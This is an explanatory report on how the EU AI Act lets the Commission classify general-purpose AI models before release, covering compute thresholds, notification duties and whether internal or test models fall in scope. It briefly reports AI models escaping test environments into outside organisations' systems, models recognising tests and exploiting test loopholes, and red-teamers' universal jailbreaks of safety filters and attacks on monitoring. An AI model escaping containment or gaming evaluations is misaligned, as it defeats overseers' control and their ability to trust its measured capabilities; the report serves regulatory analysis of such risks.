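# Can a regulator classify an AI model before it is released? Investigatory powers, self-reporting and pre-release access

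## What does it mean to classify a model, and what must a regulator know to do it?

Some laws on artificial intelligence (AI) sort models into classes and place heavier duties on the developers of the most capable ones. Classifying a model means legally placing it in one of these classes, which determines the rules its developer must follow. The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets out a procedure for this, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, applies. The Act covers "general-purpose AI models", and its upper class consists of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The procedure is hard to apply before release because a developer knows a good deal about a model well before anyone else can try it, so the regulator has to rely largely on information the developer holds.

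### General-purpose models, and why the law singles out the strongest

A model of this kind is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights that a training algorithm adjusts until the network produces good text, images or other output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with guidance from over 100 experts, distinguishes the model from the product around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. The AI Act has rules for both, but its systemic-risk class covers only models.

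*Article 3* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act loosely defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and fits into a variety of other products. Because this is hard to check, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. For many large language models, the number of operations (the training compute) is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. One of the Commission's worked examples has 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, just below the threshold.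 What a model can actually do overrides the rule in either direction. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

The Act's drafters at first meant to regulate only applications. They added the underlying models after ChatGPT launched in 2022, as Bertuzzi recounts in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* One model can underlie thousands of products, so a fault in it can affect many of them. The upper class rests on a further premise, stated in *Recital 111*, part of the preamble in the European Commission's edition, that systemic risks come from particularly high capabilities. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these risks, including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

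Providers, the Act's word for developers who place a model on the market, must test models in the upper class, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to Bertuzzi, industry groups complain that the Act moves money from engineers to lawyers. That complaint is weaker for the heaviest duties, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, which few companies can pay.

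### From training run to public release

Developers first collect, filter and clean data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run the data through the network for weeks or months, producing a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine it, typically alternating between further training and tests until the results meet their specifications. Engineers then build the model into a system, adding filters and tools, and deploy it. Bengio and colleagues, who set out these stages, stress that they overlap and repeat.

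*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Unlike internal testing, which examines what a model can do, internal deployment means that staff rely on the model for real work. The model often has fewer safeguards than a customer would meet and more privileges, such as reading the company's own code or launching training runs. Anthropic's Mythos model is a recent example. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's description of it as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Before releasing Mythos, Anthropic also voluntarily published detailed test results, which included a jump in the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

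External deployment can begin with a few private customers and later extend to the public. The most important event under the AI Act is "placing on the market", which means the first supply of the model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

The European Commission interprets a model's lifecycle as beginning at the start of the large pre-training run. Any later changes by the same provider are part of that lifecycle and do not create a new model. This is convenient for a regulator, because the legal object being classified stays the same. However, the version tested in spring can behave quite differently from the version customers get in autumn, even though both are legally the same model.

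### Classifying, evaluating, authorising, enforcing

People often use these words as if they were interchangeable, and arguments about whether regulators "check" AI models go wrong as a result.

Classifying a model means deciding which rules apply to it. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes above a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A regulator can apply the compute threshold without anyone having run the model.

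Evaluating a model means finding out what it can do. Evaluators give it standard sets of tasks (benchmarks) or try to make it misbehave (red-teaming). Their findings may inform a classification but have no legal effect of their own.

Authorising a product means permitting its sale, as regulators do with medicines. Kwon and Casper point out that American drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to their regulator before and during testing. As Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, the Act has a similar procedure for independent bodies to assess high-risk AI systems before they enter the EU market. General-purpose models have no such procedure. A provider whose model falls into the systemic-risk class takes on duties but does not have to wait for a licence.

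To enforce is to act against a provider that breaks its duties, and the Commission can do so with fines, restrictions or a recall.

To classify a model, a regulator has to compare its capabilities with those of the most advanced models. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to change. The regulator therefore has to know both how capable the model is and where the frontier currently lies, and information about the frontier quickly goes out of date. The regulator does not have to show that the model is unsafe. The Commission's guidelines state explicitly that good safeguards, in place or planned, are not grounds for leaving a model out of the class. They count only towards the duty to reduce risk once the model is in it.

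### Who does what, and since when

In the EU, the Commission classifies models and enforces the rules through its AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and can send it a "qualified alert" about a model, which may lead to a classification decision. The panel held its first meeting only shortly before August 2026. According to Bertuzzi, the Office has limited resources and competes with private firms for talent, and it plans to get help from both the panel and a pool of specialised safety companies.

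Some government bodies outside the EU's procedure evaluate models without classifying them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation, tests advanced models, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the Department of Commerce, does comparable work. Anthropic and OpenAI gave both access to non-public versions of the filters that screen their models' inputs and outputs. The government testers found several ways round the filters, including "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used those findings to strengthen the filters.

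Private evaluators also do this work. The best known is METR, an American non-profit. One of its staff, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found new vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues collect these cases as evidence that outside scrutiny improves safety practice. The cases are good evidence for that claim but less relevant to classification, because the testers were looking for weaknesses in safeguards, and a model's class does not depend on its safeguards.

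The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for classifying general-purpose models, and its duties for their providers, have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). EU lawmakers have since postponed much of the Act, but not the dates for general-purpose models. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the delay applies to high-risk systems, whose main requirements now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

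For a year, then, developers had to report models that met the criteria, but the Commission could not compel them to answer its questions. It relied on "technical compliance dialogues", meetings in which providers explained how they assess and reduce risk. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* still describes these talks as the first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where talks are not enough. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026.

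### The evidence, and who holds it

A regulator could draw on five kinds of evidence to classify a model. They are created at different times, and the developer initially holds most of them.

| Evidence | Who holds it | When it first exists |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer; a company that rents out the chips may know part of it | As a forecast before the main training run, as a total when training ends |
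| Capability test results | The developer, plus any outside tester it works with | As a forecast before training, as measurements once a version runs |
| Direct testing by a regulator or its experts | The tester, once it has access to the model | When a working version exists |
| Internal documents | The developer | From the planning stage onwards |
| Number of users | The provider | After release |

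Compute can be estimated earliest because a developer has to reserve the chips before it can train anything. It is the number of chips multiplied by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they actually reach. An outsider can seldom observe any of these four figures. The European Commission asks for an estimate accurate to within 30 percent and concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. It is also becoming a worse one. Bengio and colleagues find that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer while it answers. The training total doesn't include computation during use, so two models with the same total can differ a good deal in what they can do.

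Test results measure capability more directly. Before training, a developer can extrapolate them from smaller models, and the Commission accepts such forecasts when a provider argues that its model falls short of the frontier. Once a version of the model runs, the developer can test it. But the results can understate what a model can do or overstate it, so a regulator cannot correct for both errors by adding a safety margin. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often and exploit loopholes in the tests, which is why Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before deployment. They also report that benchmark scores often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. Recital 111 of the Act partly acknowledges the limits of early testing, stating that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after it reaches the market.

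Direct testing lets a regulator choose its own questions, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested. It also requires access to the model, which only the developer can provide before release.

User numbers are the clearest evidence on the list, but they are the least useful before release. They work well for products already in use, as the EU's Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms and search engines, shows. Its strictest tier begins at 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* describes how the Commission placed ChatGPT in that tier as a search engine on 31 August 2026, after OpenAI had reported around 159 million monthly users of its search function. Roblox, a gaming platform, entered the same tier with roughly 46.6 million. The AI Act also lists the number of business and end users among the criteria for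 a Commission decision, but an unreleased model has none. Recital 111 refers to the number of users a model "may affect", which leaves room for a projection. A company about to put a new model into a popular product could make a fairly good one, but it would still be the company's own estimate.

Most of the remaining information a regulator needs is in the developer's internal documents. The criteria for a Commission decision include the size and quality of the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, and a developer will have much of this in writing before release. The developer also has information that benchmarks don't capture. Anthropic, for instance, estimated that Mythos Preview increased its staff's productivity by a factor of four on average. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers routinely report such information, including how long internal models work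 without human steering, what share of the company's internal computing they use, and how far ahead they are of the public versions. They acknowledge that some of these figures are commercially sensitive, since a competitor could learn from them that a new training run is under way, and propose that developers report the sensitive figures to regulators confidentially.

A regulator can only ask for documents about a model it has some reason to think exists. It can learn about a released model from users, researchers, journalists and rivals, but it has no such signals for a model used only internally. Kwon and Casper call this problem circular, because oversight requires information that the regulator could compel only through oversight.

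## Does the law reach a model that has not been released?

A regulator can only classify models that its law covers, and lawmakers wrote the AI Act with products that reach the EU market in mind. The Act clearly applies once a provider supplies a model to customers in the EU. Before then, the answer depends on whether the model will ever reach the market, who uses it in the meantime, and how much weight a court would give the Act's preamble. No court has ruled on this yet. The question became urgent in the summer of 2026, when models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems and the Commission had to explain why the Act applied.

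### What the articles leave out

Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to providers who place AI systems on the EU market or "put them into service" there. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, either to someone else or for the provider's own use in the Union, so a company that builds an AI system purely for its own European staff can come under the Act. For a general-purpose model on its own, the article mentions only placing on the market.

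Other provisions narrow the scope further. Pistillo (2025) examines them in detail in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service, although the Act still covers testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The definition of "general-purpose AI model" in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

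That definition is the biggest obstacle to classification. The Commission cannot classify a model that falls outside it, however capable the model is. The definition of a provider causes a similar difficulty, because a company with no product on the EU market is not yet a provider.

The exclusions end when the model is released. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns academics that they may come under the Act just by publishing a model alongside a paper on a site such as GitHub. Lawmakers could have clarified how the Act treats unreleased models when they postponed parts of it in July 2026, but they did not change the core requirements, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

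### What the preamble and the guidelines add

At least some of the recitals in the Act's preamble support the opposite reading. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, and Pistillo cites rulings of the EU's Court of Justice for both points.

Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and places that system on the market or puts it into service, the model also counts as placed on the market, and the duties for models apply. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a law firm's commentary, calls this a legal fiction because nobody has supplied the model separately. In the edition on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the recital exempts a provider that uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

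The recital then qualifies the exception by stating that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, because of the harm they could do. This is circular for a regulator, because an internal model is exempt from the duties unless it has systemic risk. The regulator would have to classify the model to find out whether it had any authority over the model.

Under Recital 112, developers should notify the AI Office once they know that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can be before training ends. This only makes sense if the Act applies in some way to models still in training. But the stated purpose of early notification is to help the Office anticipate models coming to market, and that purpose does not cover a model that its developer never means to sell.

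The Commission relies most on the idea of a lifecycle. Providers of systemic-risk models must assess risks and protect the model throughout its lifecycle, a duty that Freshfields, another law firm, traces to recitals 114 and 115. Soares (2026) asked the Commission about models in testing for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, and it answered that the duties run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired.

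The lifecycle rule is weaker evidence about scope than it sounds, because it determines only how far back the duties reach for models the Act covers. The guidelines, as quoted by PPC Land, require providers to draw up documentation "for each model placed on the market" and keep it current throughout the lifecycle. Pistillo also distinguishes which models are covered from how far back the duties reach.

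Under the lifecycle rule, the original provider's later changes never create a new model, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that this holds both before and after market placement. If a company has released one version of a model and keeps a stronger version, built from the same pre-training run, for its own staff, the Commission would treat the two as one model that is already on the market. The internal version would then come under the Act, whether or not internal deployment alone would bring it in. To apply this rule, though, the Commission would need to know how the company trained both versions, and that information is in the company's own records.

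### Pistillo's case for covering internal use

The Act does not expressly mention internal deployment, unlike California's SB 53, which requires large developers to assess the risks of using their own models internally. In a memorandum on the question, Pistillo finds four routes by which the Act could still apply. All four start from AI systems, so extending them to models takes a further step.

The Act most straightforwardly reaches an unreleased model through "putting into service", which includes supply "for own use in the Union". The Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish between internal and external users. On a fairly natural reading, a developer that gives its European staff an internal coding agent has therefore supplied a system for its own use in the Union. This applies wherever the developer has its headquarters.

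Pistillo also argues, less successfully, that a company's use of its own model to run its business counts as "placing on the market". The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to product law, describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, so Pistillo reasons that supply "in the course of a commercial activity" need not mean a sale. Pistillo concedes that this reading strains the ordinary meaning of the words and nearly erases the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

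One piece of evidence for this route is also weaker than the memorandum suggests. Pistillo quotes the Commission's guidelines as listing a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. According to both Bird & Bird and the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the full example covers such a model only if the processes are essential for providing a product or service to third parties or affect the rights of people in the Union.

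The Act could also reach an unreleased model through its users. It applies to "deployers" located in the Union, meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority. Staff in a Paris or Dublin office would qualify, even if colleagues in San Francisco built the system.

Under the last route, the Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU when people in the Union use the system's output. Pistillo's example is a foreign developer that runs a research system entirely abroad and shares the results with its European employees, who use them in their work. This route is the broadest. Read literally, it would mean that a single research memo sent to a European office could bring a system in another country under EU law, and a court might well look for a way to limit it.

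Pistillo uses recital 97 to extend the argument from systems to models. A model is of little use to a company's staff until someone connects it to tools, data and permissions, which makes it part of an AI system. Under the recital, the model counts as placed on the market if the company puts that system into service internally. Pistillo also argues that if the Act covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, it would cover a company's weaker internal tools and leave out its most capable ones.

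This is the weakest step in the argument, because it rests on a recital, while the article that the recital interprets mentions only placing on the market for models. The same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes, which Pistillo quotes in a footnote but does not incorporate into the argument. The exception does not necessarily defeat the argument, since models with systemic risk should always be subject to the duties. But that brings back the circularity, and a court would still have to decide how much a recital can add to an article that does not mention unreleased models.

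The other main objection is based on the Act's research exclusions. Pistillo reads Article 2(6) narrowly, as covering a model only if its developer built it solely for scientific research and uses it only for that. On this reading, a general-purpose model that also helps researchers isn't excluded, because recital 25 keeps any other system used for research under the Act. This is the most convincing part of the memorandum, because developers train their leading models for many uses and for sale, and could hardly claim that science was the sole purpose.

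The term "scientific" is harder to define. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither. Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction based on scale and purpose. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, whereas product-oriented research includes scaling up production. Applied to AI, this distinction would exempt small models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the failure, and models they build to study how neural networks compute. It would not exempt work on better training methods or more efficient use of chips.

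The analogy helps only with the easy cases. Neural networks have no obvious equivalent of a tonne, and plenty of pure science is done on an enormous scale, as Pistillo acknowledges with the example of CERN's particle collider. The EU's data protection law defines scientific research much more broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work, and a developer would certainly cite it. Basic findings also become products. For example, an internal model might devise a new way of learning that the company later builds into everything it sells.

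Pistillo sees less of a conflict with Article 2(8), reading it to exclude only what a company does to a model before anyone deploys it, inside or outside the company. On this reading, the exclusion ends when the company gives staff the model for real work, because that is deployment. The memorandum concludes that the provisions are consistent and that the Act covers internal deployment, with an exemption for purely scientific models. Pistillo still calls the question open.

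Nine months later, Andrš (2026) took the same side in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article in the legal publication *Lawfare*. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. He is particularly concerned with AI systems that help create their own successors, which often happens through internal deployment, and points to a recent case.

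### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Next Web, two models were involved, including OpenAI's flagship, Sol. OpenAI later wrote in a technical report, quoted by Andrš, that an "internal-only research model" had the "broadest confirmed role in the incident". At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, identifies these models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal test model. In September, Google reported a similar case involving a Gemini model.

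Article 2(8) excludes testing before a model goes on the market, so it gives little protection to a company that was testing a model it had already released in the EU, and far more to one testing a model that only its own researchers had used. OpenAI's case seems to include both kinds of model.

The Commission has defended its authority in two statements, both of which make that authority depend on an effect in the EU. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the law can be enforced against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if the provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express. An unnamed official was more cautious in remarks to Euronews for *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reproduces. The official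 said "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and has an impact on the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Four members of the European Parliament disagree. They include Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, and they argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". They have a political reason to stress the gap, since they want the EU to revive the AI liability rules it shelved. Even so, Benifei helped write the text, and it is awkward for the Commission that he reads it this way. (He did tell Soares that the AI Office has strong powers, but he was speaking of models on the EU market.)

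Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, took the same view in the Euronews report. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," he said, and he called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that somebody had put into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less definite when Soares interviewed him. He sees no consensus, because the Act is product legislation and it is unclear what its concepts mean for a model that never formally entered the market but interacted with real systems.

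The Act's text favours Scannell's argument about escapes. Putting into service means supplying a system for use, and a company whose model breaks out has not supplied it to anyone. Article 2(1) does not mention effects on the market as a trigger. Its closest provision is the rule on output used in the Union, which applies to AI systems. The carve-out for testing in real-world conditions hardly fits an accident, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose. The virus comparison is a good reason to have a rule covering escapes, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one.

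The Commission may have a better argument if it treats the escapes as evidence of a breach instead of as product launches. People who spoke to Bloomberg for *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's research exemptions. They also said the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027, though officially it says only that it is assessing the companies' replies to its requests for information. A provider with a systemic-risk model on the market must assess that model's risks throughout its lifecycle, including the risks of testing it. The argument should therefore work for a released model, such as a company's flagship. For a research model with a separate pre-training run, it has the same problem of scope as before.

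The Commission already treats some testing as covered by the Act. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that it has asked developers whether their models run in environments they cannot escape. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier escape, in May. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The first court cases may follow, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

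Even a complete victory for the Commission would help little with classification, because a rule that applies when a model escapes gives the regulator authority only after something has gone wrong. The regulator would still have no authority under that rule over an equally capable model that its developer keeps securely contained.

### A model still in training

A developer might be three weeks into a pre-training run that will pass 10^25 operations, with nobody outside the training team having used the model. On the wording of Articles 2(8) and 3(63), the Act does not apply to that model yet. Pistillo broadly agrees, though the memorandum leaves open whether the exclusion covers planning, pre-training and post-training or only some of them. On the Commission's lifecycle reading, however, the duty to assess and reduce risks has already begun.

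If the developer does release the model, the two readings are easier to reconcile than they look. The Commission could wait until the model is on the market and then examine how the developer managed the model's risks during training. In effect, the developer would have owed the duties all along, but only because it later released the model. If it abandons the model or keeps it in-house, those duties never apply.

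The notification duty is hard to reconcile with this compromise, because it starts when a provider knows its model will meet the threshold. The duty is in an article of the Act as well as in recital 112, and it would lose much of its purpose if nothing bound the developer until release. A court would have to decide whether Article 2(8) removes every obligation connected with a model in training, or only stops the Act from regulating the research itself. The notification duty supports the narrower reading of the exclusion, which would at least let the Commission learn that the model exists and begin classifying it. A developer could still object that its unfinished model did not yet meet the legal definition in Article 3(63).

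### A model that only the developer's staff use

Once a model is trained, the developer's engineers may use it every day to write code and run experiments, long before its release. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before it was released. The first question is whether the unreleased model shares a pre-training run with a model already on the EU market. If it does, the Commission can treat the two as the same model, and the Act covers the unreleased one.

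It is harder to say whether the Act covers a model with its own pre-training run. Pistillo reads the Act as covering such a model once the company builds it into a system and gives that system to staff in the EU. If all the staff are in California, on this reading the Act could apply only through the use of the system's output in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, coverage depends on whether the internal work is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the Union. A strict reading of Article 2(1) excludes the model in all these cases because nobody has placed it on the market.

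A court would have to decide whether recital 97 can make internal use of a system count as placing the model inside it on the market. It would also have to interpret the research exclusion in Article 3(63), which covers models "used for research". That could mean models that researchers are still studying and improving, or include finished models that carry out research for the company. The recital limits the exclusion to models whose sole purpose is research, development and prototyping, but the word "sole" does not appear in the article.

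The Commission's case would be strongest for an internal model that helps to run a commercial service, for example by screening customers' requests. It would be weakest for a model used only to help build its successors, which is the use that worries Pistillo and Andrš most. A developer could describe that use as pure research, while the Commission could reply that a company whose business is selling models needs the work that produces them; either argument could succeed.

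### A model for selected partners outside the EU

Developers sometimes offer a new model to a few organisations first. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes how Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to vetted partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing, to limit misuse and give cyber defenders time to prepare. If every partner in such a programme is outside the EU and none of them uses the model there, the Act probably does not apply to the model, because the developer has supplied it commercially but not on the Union market.

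Supplying the model to even one partner in the EU would change that, because the definition of placing on the market sets no minimum number of customers. The supply would also no longer be internal, so the exception for purely internal processes would not apply.

Multinational partners are the difficult case. An American bank might sign the contract in New York and let its Frankfurt staff use the model through the cloud. A court would have to decide whether the developer had supplied the model on the Union market or the bank had taken it there. It would probably look at what the contract allowed and whether the developer could see where requests came from. The output rule might also apply, for instance if a partner outside the EU used the system to produce work for European clients, but that rule covers the system, not the model. To reach the model, the Commission would again need to rely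 on recital 97, which requires the system to be on the market or in service. The Act defines those terms as referring to the Union market and to use in the Union.

A developer can therefore sell a model abroad for months while the Commission has no clear right to classify it. The Commission would at least know that the model exists and could ask the partners what the model can do, but they would not have to answer.

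## How does a model get classified when its developer reports it?

Under Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, a developer that plans to sell a model in the EU must determine whether the model belongs in the systemic-risk class and, if it does, tell the Commission. The developer determines this mostly by calculating training compute, which it can do before training starts, so its report can be the Commission's earliest notice of a powerful model. The report need not include much about what the model can do.

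### From high-impact capabilities to a number

A model with high-impact (frontier-level) capabilities counts as a systemic-risk model without any decision by the European Commission. According to the Commission's guidelines, the extra duties apply to its provider as soon as the model has those capabilities.

The law has no settled way to measure these capabilities. Article 51 refers to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, which the European Commission is supposed to specify in delegated acts (secondary rules it can adopt without reopening the Act). For now, classification depends on the presumption that applies above 10^25 operations. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from the Commission dated spring 2025, puts the cost of a training run of that size at tens of millions of euros.

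A model below the threshold could also have high-impact capabilities, and the duty to notify in Article 52 depends on those capabilities. Compute is only evidence of them. The European Commission applies the duty more narrowly. In its answers to frequently asked questions, it states that it does not expect providers of models below 10^25 operations to notify it, or to meet the safety and security duties, unless it has designated the model. (The guidelines make an exception for some modified models.) On the Commission's reading, a developer that finds its smaller model performing at the frontier therefore does not have to report it, although the model is already in the class under the wording of Article 51.

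### A 90-day training run

Suppose a developer plans a language model with 200 billion active weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data. Under the usual approximation, C ≈ 6ND, with N weights and D tokens, its training compute is:

C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations

A steady 90-day run would use 2 × 10^23 operations a day and cross the threshold on day 50.

The estimate of 1.8 × 10^25 counts only active weights, the ones the model uses to process each token. The Commission defines N as the total number of weights, and it offers this formula only for some dense models, which use every weight for every token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. If the model in the example had a trillion weights in total, the formula would give 9 × 10^25, which is five times too high. The guidelines' more general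 method multiplies the number of passes through the network by the operations in each pass. For a mixture of experts, that comes to roughly six times the active weights times the tokens, which again gives 1.8 × 10^25.

The Commission's worked example of its hardware method assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and reaches half of that in use. On those figures, the 90-day run needs about 4,700 chips, and a leading developer with 100,000 of them would cross the threshold in less than two and a half days.

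The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". If the two weeks started only when the model crossed the threshold, the developer in the example would have until day 64 to give notice, and the developer with 100,000 chips could use nearly 7 × 10^25 operations, almost seven times the threshold, before its notice was due.

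The "becomes known" wording brings the deadline forward. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112* explains that developers allocate compute in advance, so they can tell before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. Under the guidelines, providers should make the estimate before the large pre-training run begins. If the developer in the example does so 30 days ahead, it must notify the Commission at least 16 days before training starts. If it waits until the first day of training, its notice is due on day 14, 50 days earlier than under the crossing rule. The recital adds that early notice matters most for models whose developers plan to release the weights openly, because compliance is harder to ensure after such a release.

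The Commission interprets "known" broadly. Under its guidelines, a provider may have to notify once it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to reach the threshold. A developer could object that planning to reach the threshold is different from knowing that the model will reach it, since training runs fail and budgets change. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

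The permitted error of 30 percent makes no difference in the example, because the true figure would be between 1.3 and 2.3 × 10^25. But a provider could honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 when the true total is just over the threshold. The Commission therefore expects providers with estimates below the threshold to keep tracking their compute throughout training and the rest of the model's lifecycle, and to notify it if the total reaches 10^25.

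### What the developer sends, and how it can object

A developer that accepts the classification can submit a short notification. Under the guidelines, it needs only to give the compute estimate to two significant figures and describe how it arrived at that estimate, including any approximations.

A developer that doesn't want its model classified as posing systemic risk has to send much more information. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it may argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The obvious argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. To support it, the developer should supply whatever it has on the model's actual or expected capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the architecture, the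 number of weights, the training data and techniques, the tools the model is likely to use and the length of text it can handle at once.

Oddly, the notification procedure therefore gives the Commission the most pre-release detail about models whose developers consider them unremarkable. A frontier developer has no exception to argue for, so it can send just its estimate of training compute and the method used to calculate it.

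The burden of proof is on the developer, and the Commission will ask whether the developer's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. With compute of 1.8 × 10^25, the developer in the example would have a better case than one with ten times as much. But if it objects before training, it has to rely on forecasts, and a forecast based on smaller models could easily miss what later post-training will add.

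A developer's objection does not suspend its duties. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the developer a draft decision and let it see the file and respond. After a rejection, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only on the day the developer learns of the decision. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide, so a developer could well release its model while still waiting for an answer.

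After the Commission accepts a developer's arguments, the developer must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information it supplied proves to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also consider information that arrives after the notification and set conditions for a later reassessment. This is useful for a model still in training, because the Commission can replace a forecast with measurements once a version of the model runs.

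### Where compute misleads

The threshold applies to cumulative compute, which includes pre-training, fine-tuning, other post-training and the production of some artificial training data. A developer might use 8 × 10^24 operations in pre-training and another 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. The model would then cross the threshold only during post-training, when the company might already be using a working version internally.

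Counting post-training doesn't solve the measurement problem, because the total weights every operation equally, however much it adds to the model's abilities. The total also leaves out compute that improves a model only through what its engineers learn, such as compute used for exploratory research that leads to better training methods. Two developers could therefore report the same figure for quite different models.

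Whether a developer must count the compute used to generate artificial data depends partly on whether the data is public. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text.

#### Distillation

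In distillation, a developer trains a model, usually a smaller one, on another model's outputs. The Commission does not require the developer to count the compute used to train the larger "parent" model. If the developer in the example uses its finished model to write 10 trillion tokens of private text and then trains a model with 20 billion weights on them, that training takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Writing the text takes about two operations per active weight per token, or 4 × 10^24 in all. The total of 5.2 × 10^24 is about half the threshold. With the parent's training included, it would be 2.3 × 10^25.

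A distilled model is usually weaker than its parent, so leaving it out of the class will often be right. Excluding it is a problem when the parent is so capable that even its weaker distilled version matches other models in the class.

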